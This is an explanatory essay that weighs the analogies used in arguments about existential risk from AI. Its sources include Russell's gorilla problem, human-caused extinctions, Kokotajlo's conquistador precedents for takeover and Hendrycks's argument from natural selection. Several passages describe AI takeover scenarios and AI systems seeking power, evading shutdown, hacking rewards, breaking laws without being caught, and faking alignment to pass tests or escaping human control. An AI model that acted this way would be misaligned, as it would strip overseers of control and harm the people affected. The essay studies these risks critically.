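# Analogies in arguments about existential and civilisational risk from AI

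## What the comparisons are and how an argument from analogy works

Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concern events that have never happened, so people often reason from events that have. They point to species that humans displaced, natural selection, invasive species, and the collapse of ecosystems and societies. Some conclude that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently diminish it. Others point to the many species that live in partnership and conclude that coexistence is the more common outcome. Both groups argue by analogy. They take a fairly familiar case, called the source case, and apply something from it to a less familiar one, called the target case, which here is advanced AI.

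Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the best-known comparison the gorilla problem. As Campanella (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance, around ten million years ago, to the lineage that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Advanced AI may one day have the same relation to humans that humans now have to gorillas.

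The argument has four parts. The source case is what happened between humans and gorillas. The target case is what may happen between humans and what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls general-purpose AI, meaning systems that could quickly learn to do well at any task that people do well. The claimed shared cause is a feature of both cases that produced the outcome in the source case. Here it is intelligence, which gave humans power over other species, and Russell expects people to build systems more intelligent than themselves. The conclusion is that humans will then face the problem of keeping power, forever, over something far more powerful than themselves.

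That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because gorillas still exist, though they have lost any say in what happens to them. Intelligence is also hard to define as the cause the two cases share, as Russell grants in the same essay. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program, so no single scale ranks either of them against a person. His argument depends instead on power, which he defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

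### Likenesses, differences and the link between them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. Nobody has turned this form into a rule that separates good instances from bad ones. Counting every likeness as some support and every difference as some evidence against doesn't work, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical laws as "is congruent with", among line segments: each thing has the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it links A to B and B to C, it links A to C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that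 congruent line segments do too.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, gave a better account in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, using some terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. She listed the features of the two cases side by side in a table and sorted them. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which compares the Earth with the Moon for someone who wonders whether people live on the Moon. Known similarities, such as both bodies being spherical, make up the positive analogy. Known differences make up the negative analogy, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the Moon having none. The neutral analogy covers features that may or may not be shared, such as human inhabitants, which the Earth has and the Moon might have, as far as the inquirer knows.

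New hypotheses come from the neutral analogy. Barbour, in *Models in Science*, illustrates this with the kinetic theory of gases, in which physicists pictured a gas as tiny colliding billiard balls. The imaginary balls had mass and velocity, as real ones do, but no colour. It was left open whether they had a size that mattered or attracted one another. Once physicists assumed both, they could derive van der Waals's equations for gases under high pressure, which the simpler picture had not yielded.

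In Hesse's table, the positive analogy for the gorilla comparison has little more than one row, which is that one party is far more capable than the other. For AI, that is still a forecast. The negative analogy is larger. Gorillas did not design humans, train them or choose their aims, whereas people will have given the machines the objectives that worry Russell. Whether AI systems will pursue things that bring them into conflict with people belongs in the neutral column, and much of the dispute over AI risk is about that entry.

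Sorting features does not show which of them matter, so Hesse added two conditions. A causal relation must link the known likenesses to the feature carried over, and no essential feature of the source may be among the known differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges both conditions to be on the right track but too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. His prediction was reasonable even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve shared properties to this attraction.

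In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha keeps a weaker form of Hesse's requirement. Anyone arguing from analogy must state how, in the source case, the known similarities relate to the feature being carried over. The relation may be causal, explanatory, functional or merely a statistical correlation, but it must be explicit because it determines which features are critical. According to Easwaran's review of the book, the two cases must then share at least one critical feature and must not be known to differ on any.

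This is a low bar, and Easwaran worried about it for much of the book. Bartha's argument about used cars was the main thing that won the reviewer over. Suppose a buyer knows that one car is a red 2006 Toyota Prius and still counts it as an option. If she knows only that a second car is a red Toyota, she has no reason yet to rule it out, so it merits a closer look but nothing more. Likewise, an analogy that passes Bartha's test makes its conclusion plausible, in the sense of worth investigating, but does not confirm it or give it a probability.

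Anyone who uses the gorilla analogy needs to explain how humans being cleverer led to gorillas losing control of their surroundings. If it happened because humans had uses for the land and were able to take it, then the aims of AI systems are a critical feature, and the analogy might fail because people choose those aims. Russell answers that people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly, so choosing the aims protects them less than one would hope.

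Pharmacology supplies a good analogy of the same general form. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing whether synthetic compounds chemically similar to morphine relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. Schaumann based his conjecture on a similar structure and a rare shared effect, both plausibly connected with narcotic effects, and he could test it.

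Comparing heat to a fluid led scientists to a false conclusion. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), recalls that investigators in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries found that heat flows from hotter regions to colder ones much as a fluid does, and concluded that heat was a substance that nothing could create or destroy. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into each other. The analogy had looked strong because nobody had yet discovered the critical difference. The same comparison had also been very useful in working out how heat is conducted, so it makes little sense to call a comparison good or bad without saying what conclusion it is meant to support.

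Norton takes the more radical view that an argument from analogy rests on facts about its subject rather than on the comparison. Galileo saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, remembered that mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do, and inferred that the Moon had mountains as high as four miles. He could have used a face turning towards a lantern instead of the Earth, because the inference rested on the fact that the Moon's moving dark patches were shadows. By that standard, the case for AI risk has to rest on facts about AI systems, and gorillas can at most help express them. The writer Matthew Barnett makes a similar complaint, that most AI risk analogies prove little.

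### Four uses, and the evidence for each

People put analogies to at least four uses, and evidence that is ample for one can be nearly worthless for another.

The most modest use of an analogy is to explain an idea. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. A teacher uses one to explain the atom by saying that electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun. For the explanation to work, listeners must know the source, here the solar system, and the relations must match at the point in question. Support for the claim itself has to come from elsewhere. Listeners can also take in more than the speaker meant. Barbour warns that an easily grasped model isn't necessarily valid, and gives the example of physicists who pushed the likeness between light and sound too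 far and assumed that light, like sound, must travel through a medium.

An existence proof is a case showing that something can happen, without showing how likely it is. One well-documented case is enough, provided that it contradicts the claim that the thing is impossible. For example, someone might hold that Mars is too cold for life. Microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes refute that objection, but they don't show how likely life on Mars is, because Mars may lack something else that life requires, such as tides, which its moons are too small to raise. The gorilla case similarly refutes any claim that a species always keeps control of its future when a more capable one appears. It is not evidence that a machine could be more capable than humans. Russell argues for that separately, by asking what could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

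Estimating how likely something is takes much more evidence. A reference class is the set of past cases treated as similar to the one in hand, and the base rate is the share of them that had the outcome in question. Suppose a researcher lists twenty arrivals of a more capable species and finds that three led to the extinction of a rival. The base rate is 15 per cent. If the researcher had only remembered three extinctions, there would be no rate, because nobody would have counted the arrivals that didn't lead to one. An estimate therefore needs a list of cases chosen by a rule fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, and a reason to think that AI belongs on the list.

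In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill hoped to get a probability from a single comparison. On his approach, if two things share nine of ten known properties, the probability that they share any further one is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no settled way to count properties, and that the known ones are not a random sample, since an advocate will pick out similarities and a critic differences. Both objections also apply to lists of historical precedents for AI, because anyone who compiles one has to decide what counts as one case and usually has a view about AI already.

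The last use is to supply a model whose equations people can test. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit have no parts in common, but one equation describes both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes. Norton's example from engineering shows what testing involves. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube it loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy treats the two losses as the work of one mechanism, which gives an equation:

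f / 8 = St

Here f, the friction factor, measures the loss of momentum, and St, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers can get f fairly easily from differences in pressure, but heat transfer is hard to measure, so they use the equation to estimate it from f wherever the equation holds. They found by measuring that it fails for smooth (laminar) flow and for turbulent liquids, and that it is a rather poor approximation for turbulent gases.

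A biological model of AI would have to meet the same standard. To apply equations for two competing populations, for example, someone would have to define a population of AI systems, measure how fast it grows and how strongly it affects the humans around it, and then check a prediction. Calling AI an invasive species does not provide those measurements.

### Three different losses

Writers on AI risk also differ over what they expect humanity to lose, so it helps to distinguish three terms. Extinction is the death of every human. Civilisational collapse is a large, lasting loss of a society's organisation and capacity, which people may survive and recover from. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the idea in *Existential Risks*, describing an outcome that would annihilate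 Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential.

"Humanity" in that last definition covers more than the biological species, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* points out. Suppose that, over many generations, *Homo sapiens* were replaced by biological or artificial descendants who kept its institutions running and carried on what people care about. The species would be extinct, but civilisation would not have collapsed and, on Bostrom's definition, there would have been no existential catastrophe. Many people would dispute that conclusion. Those who warn of extinction by AI usually count such an extinction as an existential catastrophe because they expect no descendants of this kind.

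Permanent global totalitarianism, which the same entry lists beside extinction, would be an existential catastrophe without extinction or collapse, since people would go on living under a highly organised state. The fall of the Western Roman Empire was a collapse but not an extinction or an existential catastrophe, because the population survived and complex societies later developed in the same territory. Bostrom's early paper classes even a world war fought with conventional weapons as an endurable risk, on the grounds that humanity could eventually recover.

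These distinctions limit what each source case can be evidence for. Fallen societies may provide a base rate for collapse, and the fossil record may provide one for species extinction. But humanity has never undergone an existential catastrophe, so its history provides no base rate for one.

The main comparisons fall into four groups. In the table, a tipping point is a threshold past which a system shifts to a different state and does not easily return, and mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both.

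| Comparison | Source case | Claimed shared cause | Loss predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Humans and gorillas; invasions by more capable species | Greater capability gives one party power over the other | Loss of human control over the future, possibly extinction |
| Selection | Evolution by natural selection | Systems vary, get copied and compete, so those best at spreading prevail | Human interests give way to those of the systems that spread; possibly extinction |
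| Collapse | Failing ecosystems and fallen societies | Failures spread between connected parts, or slow erosion carries the whole past a tipping point | Civilisational collapse, or a permanent loss of human influence |
| Coexistence | Mutualism and other lasting relations between species | Each party depends on what the other provides | None for humanity as a whole, though individuals and groups may lose |

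## AI as a more capable species that displaces humans

The displacement comparison treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species on a planet that humans currently run. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave this "second species" argument its name. As Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, puts the worry, humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly what Russell calls general-purpose AI.) In numbered steps:

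1. Humans dominate other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. AI systems may come to exceed humans in those abilities.
3. If they do, they will gain the kind of power over humans that humans have over other species.
4. So humans may come to depend on the goodwill of AI systems, as other species now depend on the goodwill of humans.

Versions of this argument reach different conclusions. The one in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that AI will dominate humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* goes further and concludes that the future will have lost most of its value. That extra step doesn't follow from the other three steps unless the AI systems have goals that humans would object to.

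In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo defends four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. In the conclusion, he ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident in the first, then the last, and least confident in the two about goals, which the gorilla analogy gives no evidence about.

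### Gorillas, sparrows and chimpanzees

The AI safety researcher Emmons quotes the passage in Russell's book *Human Compatible* that introduces the gorilla problem. Russell imagines asking the gorillas what they think of their situation and expects a very negative answer, since their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Bostrom draws the same comparison in *Superintelligence* but notes that humans, unlike the gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move.

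*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014) is about how people might waste that advantage. A flock tired from nest-building decides that an owl would make life easier. It could look after the old and the young and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl. The elder, Pastus, replies that taming sounds very hard and finding an owl egg is hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off to search. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming and soon find that Pastus was right that it is hard, especially with no owl to practise on.

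Unlike the gorillas, the sparrows seek out the more powerful creature, and for sensible reasons. The fable is about whether to find an owl or learn to tame one first. It can't support the claim that the owl is dangerous, because readers already know that owls eat small birds. Pastus, who wants to find the owl first, also has a stronger case than the story suggests, because AI developers can practise on weaker systems before they build stronger ones. However, nobody knows how far the lessons will apply to the stronger systems.

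The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the most carefully qualified version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In this version, chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if given the choice, so humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight, and lists several gaps. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species has limits, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control that humans do have. He considers the most important gap to be that people will steer much of how AI comes about, which also weakens the gorilla version. He adds that whether they will steer it well enough is a further question.

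Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at over 10 per cent. He based both estimates on a separate argument with six premises about incentives, technical difficulty and deployment, and used the comparison with chimpanzees only as background. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) still uses the comparison when he has two sentences to explain AI risk, and still denies that its logic is airtight.

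### How humans drove other species extinct

Gorillas survive, but many other species have died out. The ways those species died out are better evidence of how a more capable species displaces others than the fact that humans are dominant. Three causes account for many of these extinctions.

Humans have driven some species extinct by destroying their habitat. As San Francisco grew, builders covered the coastal dunes where the Xerces blue butterfly bred, and nobody has seen one since the early 1940s. Other species were overhunted. Settlers from Polynesia reached New Zealand about seven hundred years ago and hunted the moa, a group of large flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries. Humans also bring other animals that do harm. The dodo nested on the ground on Mauritius, and the rats, pigs and monkeys that came with sailors probably did it more harm than the sailors' hunting.

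The people in these cases were generally not trying to wipe out a species. The builders in San Francisco wanted houses, and probably few of them knew that the butterfly existed. One exception is the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator for which Tasmania's government paid bounties because farmers blamed it for killing sheep.

Hunters can easily wipe out a slow-breeding species without noticing. If a population of 1,000 large animals can grow by at most 2 per cent a year and hunters kill 3 per cent, it shrinks by 1 per cent a year. After 30 years about 740 animals remain, and an ageing hunter might blame the decline on bad seasons. After 70 years half are gone, and after about 700 years none are left.

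Applied to AI, this evidence answers the objection that machines would have no reason to hate people. They would not need one if they pursued some large project that used the land, energy or materials on which people live. The mechanism does require such a project, though, and a real conflict over resources. (Some writers reply that indifferent powers usually leave others room to live.)

### Large mammals and Neanderthals

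Over roughly the last 50,000 years of the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, most of the largest land animals outside Africa died out. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and *Diprotodon*, an Australian marsupial about the size of a rhinoceros. The extinctions happened at different times on different continents and roughly followed the spread of people. Most of Australia's giant animals had died out by about 40,000 years ago, and those of the Americas died out towards the end of the last ice age.

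The climate was changing too, and in the Americas the two explanations are hard to separate because the ice retreated at about the time hunters were spreading. Archaeologists there have found clear kill sites for mammoths and mastodons but hardly any for most of the other animals that vanished. Human footprints in New Mexico that appear to be more than 20,000 years old complicate the matter, since they would mean people lived beside these animals for thousands of years before the extinctions.

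However, many of the same kinds of animal had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. Ground sloths also survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years after the ice age ended, and died out only around the time people arrived. The moa faced no such climate upheaval. The evidence that humans were the main cause is therefore strong for islands and weaker for the continents, where light hunting may have been enough to wipe out a population that the climate had already reduced.

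Neanderthals are a closer match for humans facing AI, because they were intelligent. They made tools, used fire and hunted large animals, and their brains were about as big as those of people today. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Possible explanations include competition with modern humans, abrupt cold spells and the weakness of small, scattered groups. DNA shows that some of these groups were inbred.

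Modern humans and Neanderthals also interbred. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so the larger population of modern humans partly absorbed the Neanderthals. Researchers have not established that modern humans were individually cleverer, and a difference in numbers or in contact between groups might have been enough to displace the Neanderthals. The case is therefore weak evidence for step 1, though it better supports the claim that an intelligent population can be displaced by a rival that is not much more capable.

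In a talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asks why the Neanderthals didn't flick the "off switch" to humanity, given that they had reasons to. He answers that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. But nothing suggests that Neanderthals ever saw a threat to their whole species. Any one group would have met a few strangers at a time, over many generations, and could hardly have known that its species was in decline.

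There is no obvious way for AI to absorb humans biologically, as modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals through interbreeding, but some people hope for a technological equivalent. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and is quoted by AI Impacts, has argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that a merger of humans with AI is therefore probably the best case. His examples of merging range from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. A merger might still preserve little of humanity, since Neanderthal DNA makes up only about 2 per cent of the genomes of people with ancestry outside Africa.

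### Invaders without a shared history

Comparing AI to an invasive species draws attention to how unprepared the existing inhabitants are, rather than how clever the newcomer is. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Guam's forest birds had evolved without such a predator and had no defences against a climbing snake that hunts at night. Within a few decades, most of the native bird species had vanished from the island's forests.

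The large-mammal extinctions fit the same pattern. Africa lost the smallest share of its big animals. A common explanation is that they evolved alongside humans and their ancestors and grew wary as the hunters slowly improved, while animals elsewhere first met humans who were already skilled hunters.

The snake example slightly weakens step 1, since nobody thinks the snake beat the birds by general intelligence. But it also broadens the worry, because an AI system might do great harm without being smarter than people overall if it exploited something that human defences had never had to deal with. For example, a bank that recognises customers by their voices relies on voices being hard to copy, as they used to be.

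The two cases differ in two major ways. The birds of Guam could develop new defences only by evolving over generations, whereas a bank can change its checks in months. People also build AI, largely from human writing, and can study it before they release it, while the snake arrived from elsewhere. However, that writing may give an AI system far more information about human weaknesses than a snake has about birds.

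### Small forces and large states

Smallpox was an invader in this sense, since people in the Americas had no immunity to it. It is also the main complication in comparing AI takeover to colonial conquest. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argues against the common assumption that an AI starting with few resources would need godlike intelligence or wonder weapons to take over the world.

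Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, by Kokotajlo's count. Macmillan's textbook page *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. When the Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The inhabitants of the capital, Tenochtitlán, drove him out in 1520. He won the next year, when he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies.

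Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its emperor at a meeting and later ruled through puppets. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes these successes to technology that was better, but not overwhelmingly so, and to more experience of such ventures. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. By his figures, about 99% of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlán were not Spanish. They belonged to peoples with their own quarrels with the Aztecs, and it would be about as accurate to say that a native coalition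 overthrew the empire with Spanish help as to say that the Spanish conquered it. The Spaniards then broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the region, at first governing through local elites and the existing tribute system.

According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox helped Cortés take the Aztec capital as much as weapons and strategy did. In Peru, it had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. But Kokotajlo argues that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had begun his campaign, that it also killed his allies, and that tens of thousands of defenders still fought in the last battle. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, though he captured ports rather than whole empires.

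Part of the disagreement is about how much an epidemic weakens a state. A state that loses nine tenths of its people might keep a tenth of its strength. In that case the Aztecs and Incas still vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and the conquests remain surprising. But a state with such losses might also be unable to feed itself or pass on orders. It would then have more or less ceased to exist, and the conquests would be little evidence of what a modest lead in weapons or cunning can achieve. The second view seems closer to the truth for Peru than for Mexico, where the Aztecs could still put up a long defence.

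Even on the reading least favourable to Kokotajlo, the conquests show that a small group can take control of a far larger society when that society is divided or in crisis. He claims little more than this, and says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. But the cases do suggest a different kind of takeover from the usual picture of a war between humans and robots. He imagines one human faction with AI advisers defeating another without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

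### Intelligence or culture

The conquistadors also bear on step 1, because they belonged to the same species as the people they conquered and had the same kind of brain. The two sides differed in what they had inherited from earlier generations, such as steel, ships, horses and experience of previous conquests. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only some 12,000 years ago and industrial machinery is a few centuries old. Brains didn't improve enough in between to explain that change either. Carlsmith notes that a single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

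Among other animals, intelligence is a poor predictor of dominance. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles, but AI Impacts observes that it is not clear they have dominated beetles in any sense. Humans may owe their position more to their ability to store knowledge, pass it on and cooperate in large groups than to individual intelligence.

That is a good objection to step 1 as people usually state it, but it doesn't remove the role of cognition. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from each other, yet they have not built anything like human technology, presumably in part because of differences between their minds and ours. A more defensible version of the premise is that humans crossed a cognitive threshold that let culture accumulate, which then gave them power. This would also explain the comparison with mice, since chimpanzees are well ahead of mice but on the same side of the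 threshold.

If humans became powerful mainly through culture, a machine that was merely cleverer than any individual person would not automatically be more powerful than humanity, which has institutions, factories and billions of cooperating members. But AI systems don't have to build a culture from nothing, since they can learn from the written record of ours. Developers can also copy a trained system, and the copies can exchange information more easily than brains can. Ngo expects replication and cultural learning among many AIs to matter a great deal on the way to superintelligence. The cultural explanation therefore weakens the case for fearing a single brilliant machine more than the case for fearing a large population of cooperating ones.

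The kind of gap between humans and AI also affects how lasting the shift of power would be. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries today mostly don't wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. Colonised peoples had the mental capacity to learn to use their rulers' weapons and run their institutions, whereas gorillas lack the capacity to do the same with ours. Whether humans could catch up with advanced AI depends on whether the gap is one that learning can close.

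### The missing premise about aims

If every step of the argument holds, power shifts to AI systems, and the human future then depends on what they do. It does not follow that they will do harm. Humans had complete power over the mountain gorilla, for example, while poaching and farming were wiping it out. They still had that power when their aims changed, at least towards this one animal, and rangers and vets began to protect it. Its numbers have risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand.

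Two arguments try to fill the gap, and neither depends on the comparison with gorillas. Russell argues that a highly competent machine with a slightly wrong objective might take steps in advance to stop anyone from interfering, even if it never became conscious or invented aims of its own. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so capable agents that plan ahead would have reason to seek it. Contamination from a nuclear accident, he notes, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, whereas such an AI system would work against the people who tried to contain it. Ngo makes the related point that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence. An AI system without any such drive might have the abilities and do little with them.

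A more capable species might be hard to live under even if it meant well. The computer scientist Conitzer asks what it would have meant for humans to be successfully aligned with ants, and writes imaginary memoirs by such humans. One of them is building a bridge for his colony when he hears a cry and runs to help spear an anteater, with little thought for his own safety. Conitzer tries several kinds of ant-aligned human and finds none that seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view.

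## Natural selection among AI systems

The comparison with gorillas gives no evidence about what AI systems will aim at. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, had earlier tried to use the way machines multiply to predict how they would treat people. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (reprinted 2018), an 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he wrote that he thought machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people would one day be to them what horses and dogs are to people. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), he expected these machines to be kind, because they would still need people to feed and repair them and produce their offspring.

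Butler was at least partly joking, and his standard of kindness was low. In the letter, as printed in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, he counts sheep and cattle among the animals that people treat kindly, and claims that meat-eating has made such animals happier on the whole. But he also attached a serious condition, in a passage that The Marginalian (2022) quotes, where he says that people and machines need each other "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". Horses are an example of what can happen when dependence ends. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work.

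The physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin returned to this condition in a 1991 essay on artificial life, meaning machines or programs that reproduce themselves. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) summarise their argument that early artificial life-forms depended on people to reproduce and evolve, but that this partnership could give way to autonomous systems that modified themselves. Farmer and Belin wanted people to start shaping this evolution before it escaped their control.

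### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three.

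Variation comes from developers, who release different versions, and from users, who adapt them to their own tasks. Inheritance occurs when a developer copies and modifies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine its behaviour. Even a developer who trains a new model from scratch usually reuses older methods and data. Differential reproduction comes from deployment, since companies run more copies of the systems that do well, drop the others and imitate their rivals' successes.

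For example, suppose companies run 100 copies of each of two versions of an assistant, and a year later run 300 copies of the first and 200 of the second. The first version's share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. If only the first version spends money without asking, that habit has become more common, though nobody set out to spread it. But this counts as selection for the habit only if the habit helped cause that rise. If companies chose the first version because it was cheaper, the habit spread only because that version happened to have it, and it might vanish in the next release.

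If AI systems meet the conditions, then selection among them is not an analogy at all. It is the same process in a different material, and the argument no longer needs gorillas. (It concerns which systems spread, so it is also separate from the comparison between evolution and the training of a single model.)

However, Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples of things that evolve this way include car designs, languages and musical genres, none of which threatens to displace humanity. He replies that car designs are not agents and that political parties can't exist without people, whereas AI systems may act for themselves and eventually do without us. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on agency and independence. Lewontin's conditions establish that some selection will happen, but not how strong it will be or which traits it will favour.

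### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks expects natural selection among AI systems to favour selfish traits. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for killing these cubs would become more common than a gene for kindness to all cubs, even if no lion understood why.

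The selection pressure on AI systems comes from competition between companies and between armies. They hand over more and more work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster, and they relax supervision when months pass without a mistake. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with the looser instruction have more options, so on average they earn more, and other companies copy them. Agents also tend to last longer if their owners can't easily switch them off, or if they seem more useful than they are. Eventually AI systems help to design their successors, and people lose influence over the next generation as well as this one.

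Biologists know several ways in which selection produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that they would protect people. In reciprocity, which is Butler's argument in modern terms, each side helps because it expects help in return. This cooperation lasts only as long as people have something to offer. Kin selection favours helping those who carry the same inherited information, and AI systems would share far more of theirs with each other than with people. Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but a mixed group of people and AI systems would lose to a group of AI systems alone unless the people contributed something.

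His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but their developers could not fully explain how they worked. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, since Deep Blue was easier to understand but no better behaved.

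Usefulness to the customer is also the first item on Hendrycks's list of traits that help an AI system spread. A system that cheats its customers will lose them if they find out, so his argument is most convincing where customers can't see the harm or it falls on someone else. For example, two shops might both be happy with pricing agents that had learned, unnoticed, not to undercut each other, and only the shoppers would be harmed.

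Hendrycks contrasts this picture with an older one in which a single AI system, built by one laboratory, pursues some goal to the extreme because of a flaw in its training and suddenly takes over. The standard example is Bostrom's machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks argues that in a world with many competing systems, the paperclip machine would lose to rivals that lacked its fixation on one goal. He instead expects human control to erode gradually, which could happen without any system intending it.

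The two accounts of the danger call for different precautions. Correct training solves the problem if the danger is one badly trained machine, but if the danger is selection, one developer's success doesn't help much, because others can build less scrupulous systems that spread faster. Hendrycks recommends better training objectives, an artificial "conscience" that blocks unacceptable actions, and coalitions of AI systems that restrain any member that seeks too much power. He also wants regulation and international agreements to reduce the competition that drives selection.

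### Selection in the wild or on the farm

Dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and most dogs are friendly as a result. AI developers likewise choose which systems to copy, and they can test each one first. On this view, AI development is more like breeding, where people are in charge, than like the evolution of lions. Butler himself noticed the difference in *Darwin Among the Machines*, where he says that "human selection" acts on machines more promptly than natural selection acts on animals, but that people make mistakes in the long run and nature doesn't.

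Hendrycks has two main replies. One is that breeders get what they reward, which may not be what they want. Developers of a boat-racing program rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to go in circles hitting the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. The other is that competition limits what breeders can choose. A developer who breeds out a profitable but harmful trait may lose business to one who doesn't. He therefore finds the distinction between artificial and natural selection unhelpful, and says that nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection.

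The second reply proves less than he needs. Poultry breeders compete fiercely, and they have produced chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking, so competition can make breeding produce harmful traits. But the chickens are still entirely under the breeders' control. Breeders would lose control only if the animals could fake the desired traits or escape the farm and multiply.

Lo and Zhao model that situation. In their example, people test AI systems and cut the number of copies of any that appear to serve only themselves. Really serving people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent, and escaping to computers beyond human control by 20 per cent. The tests are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

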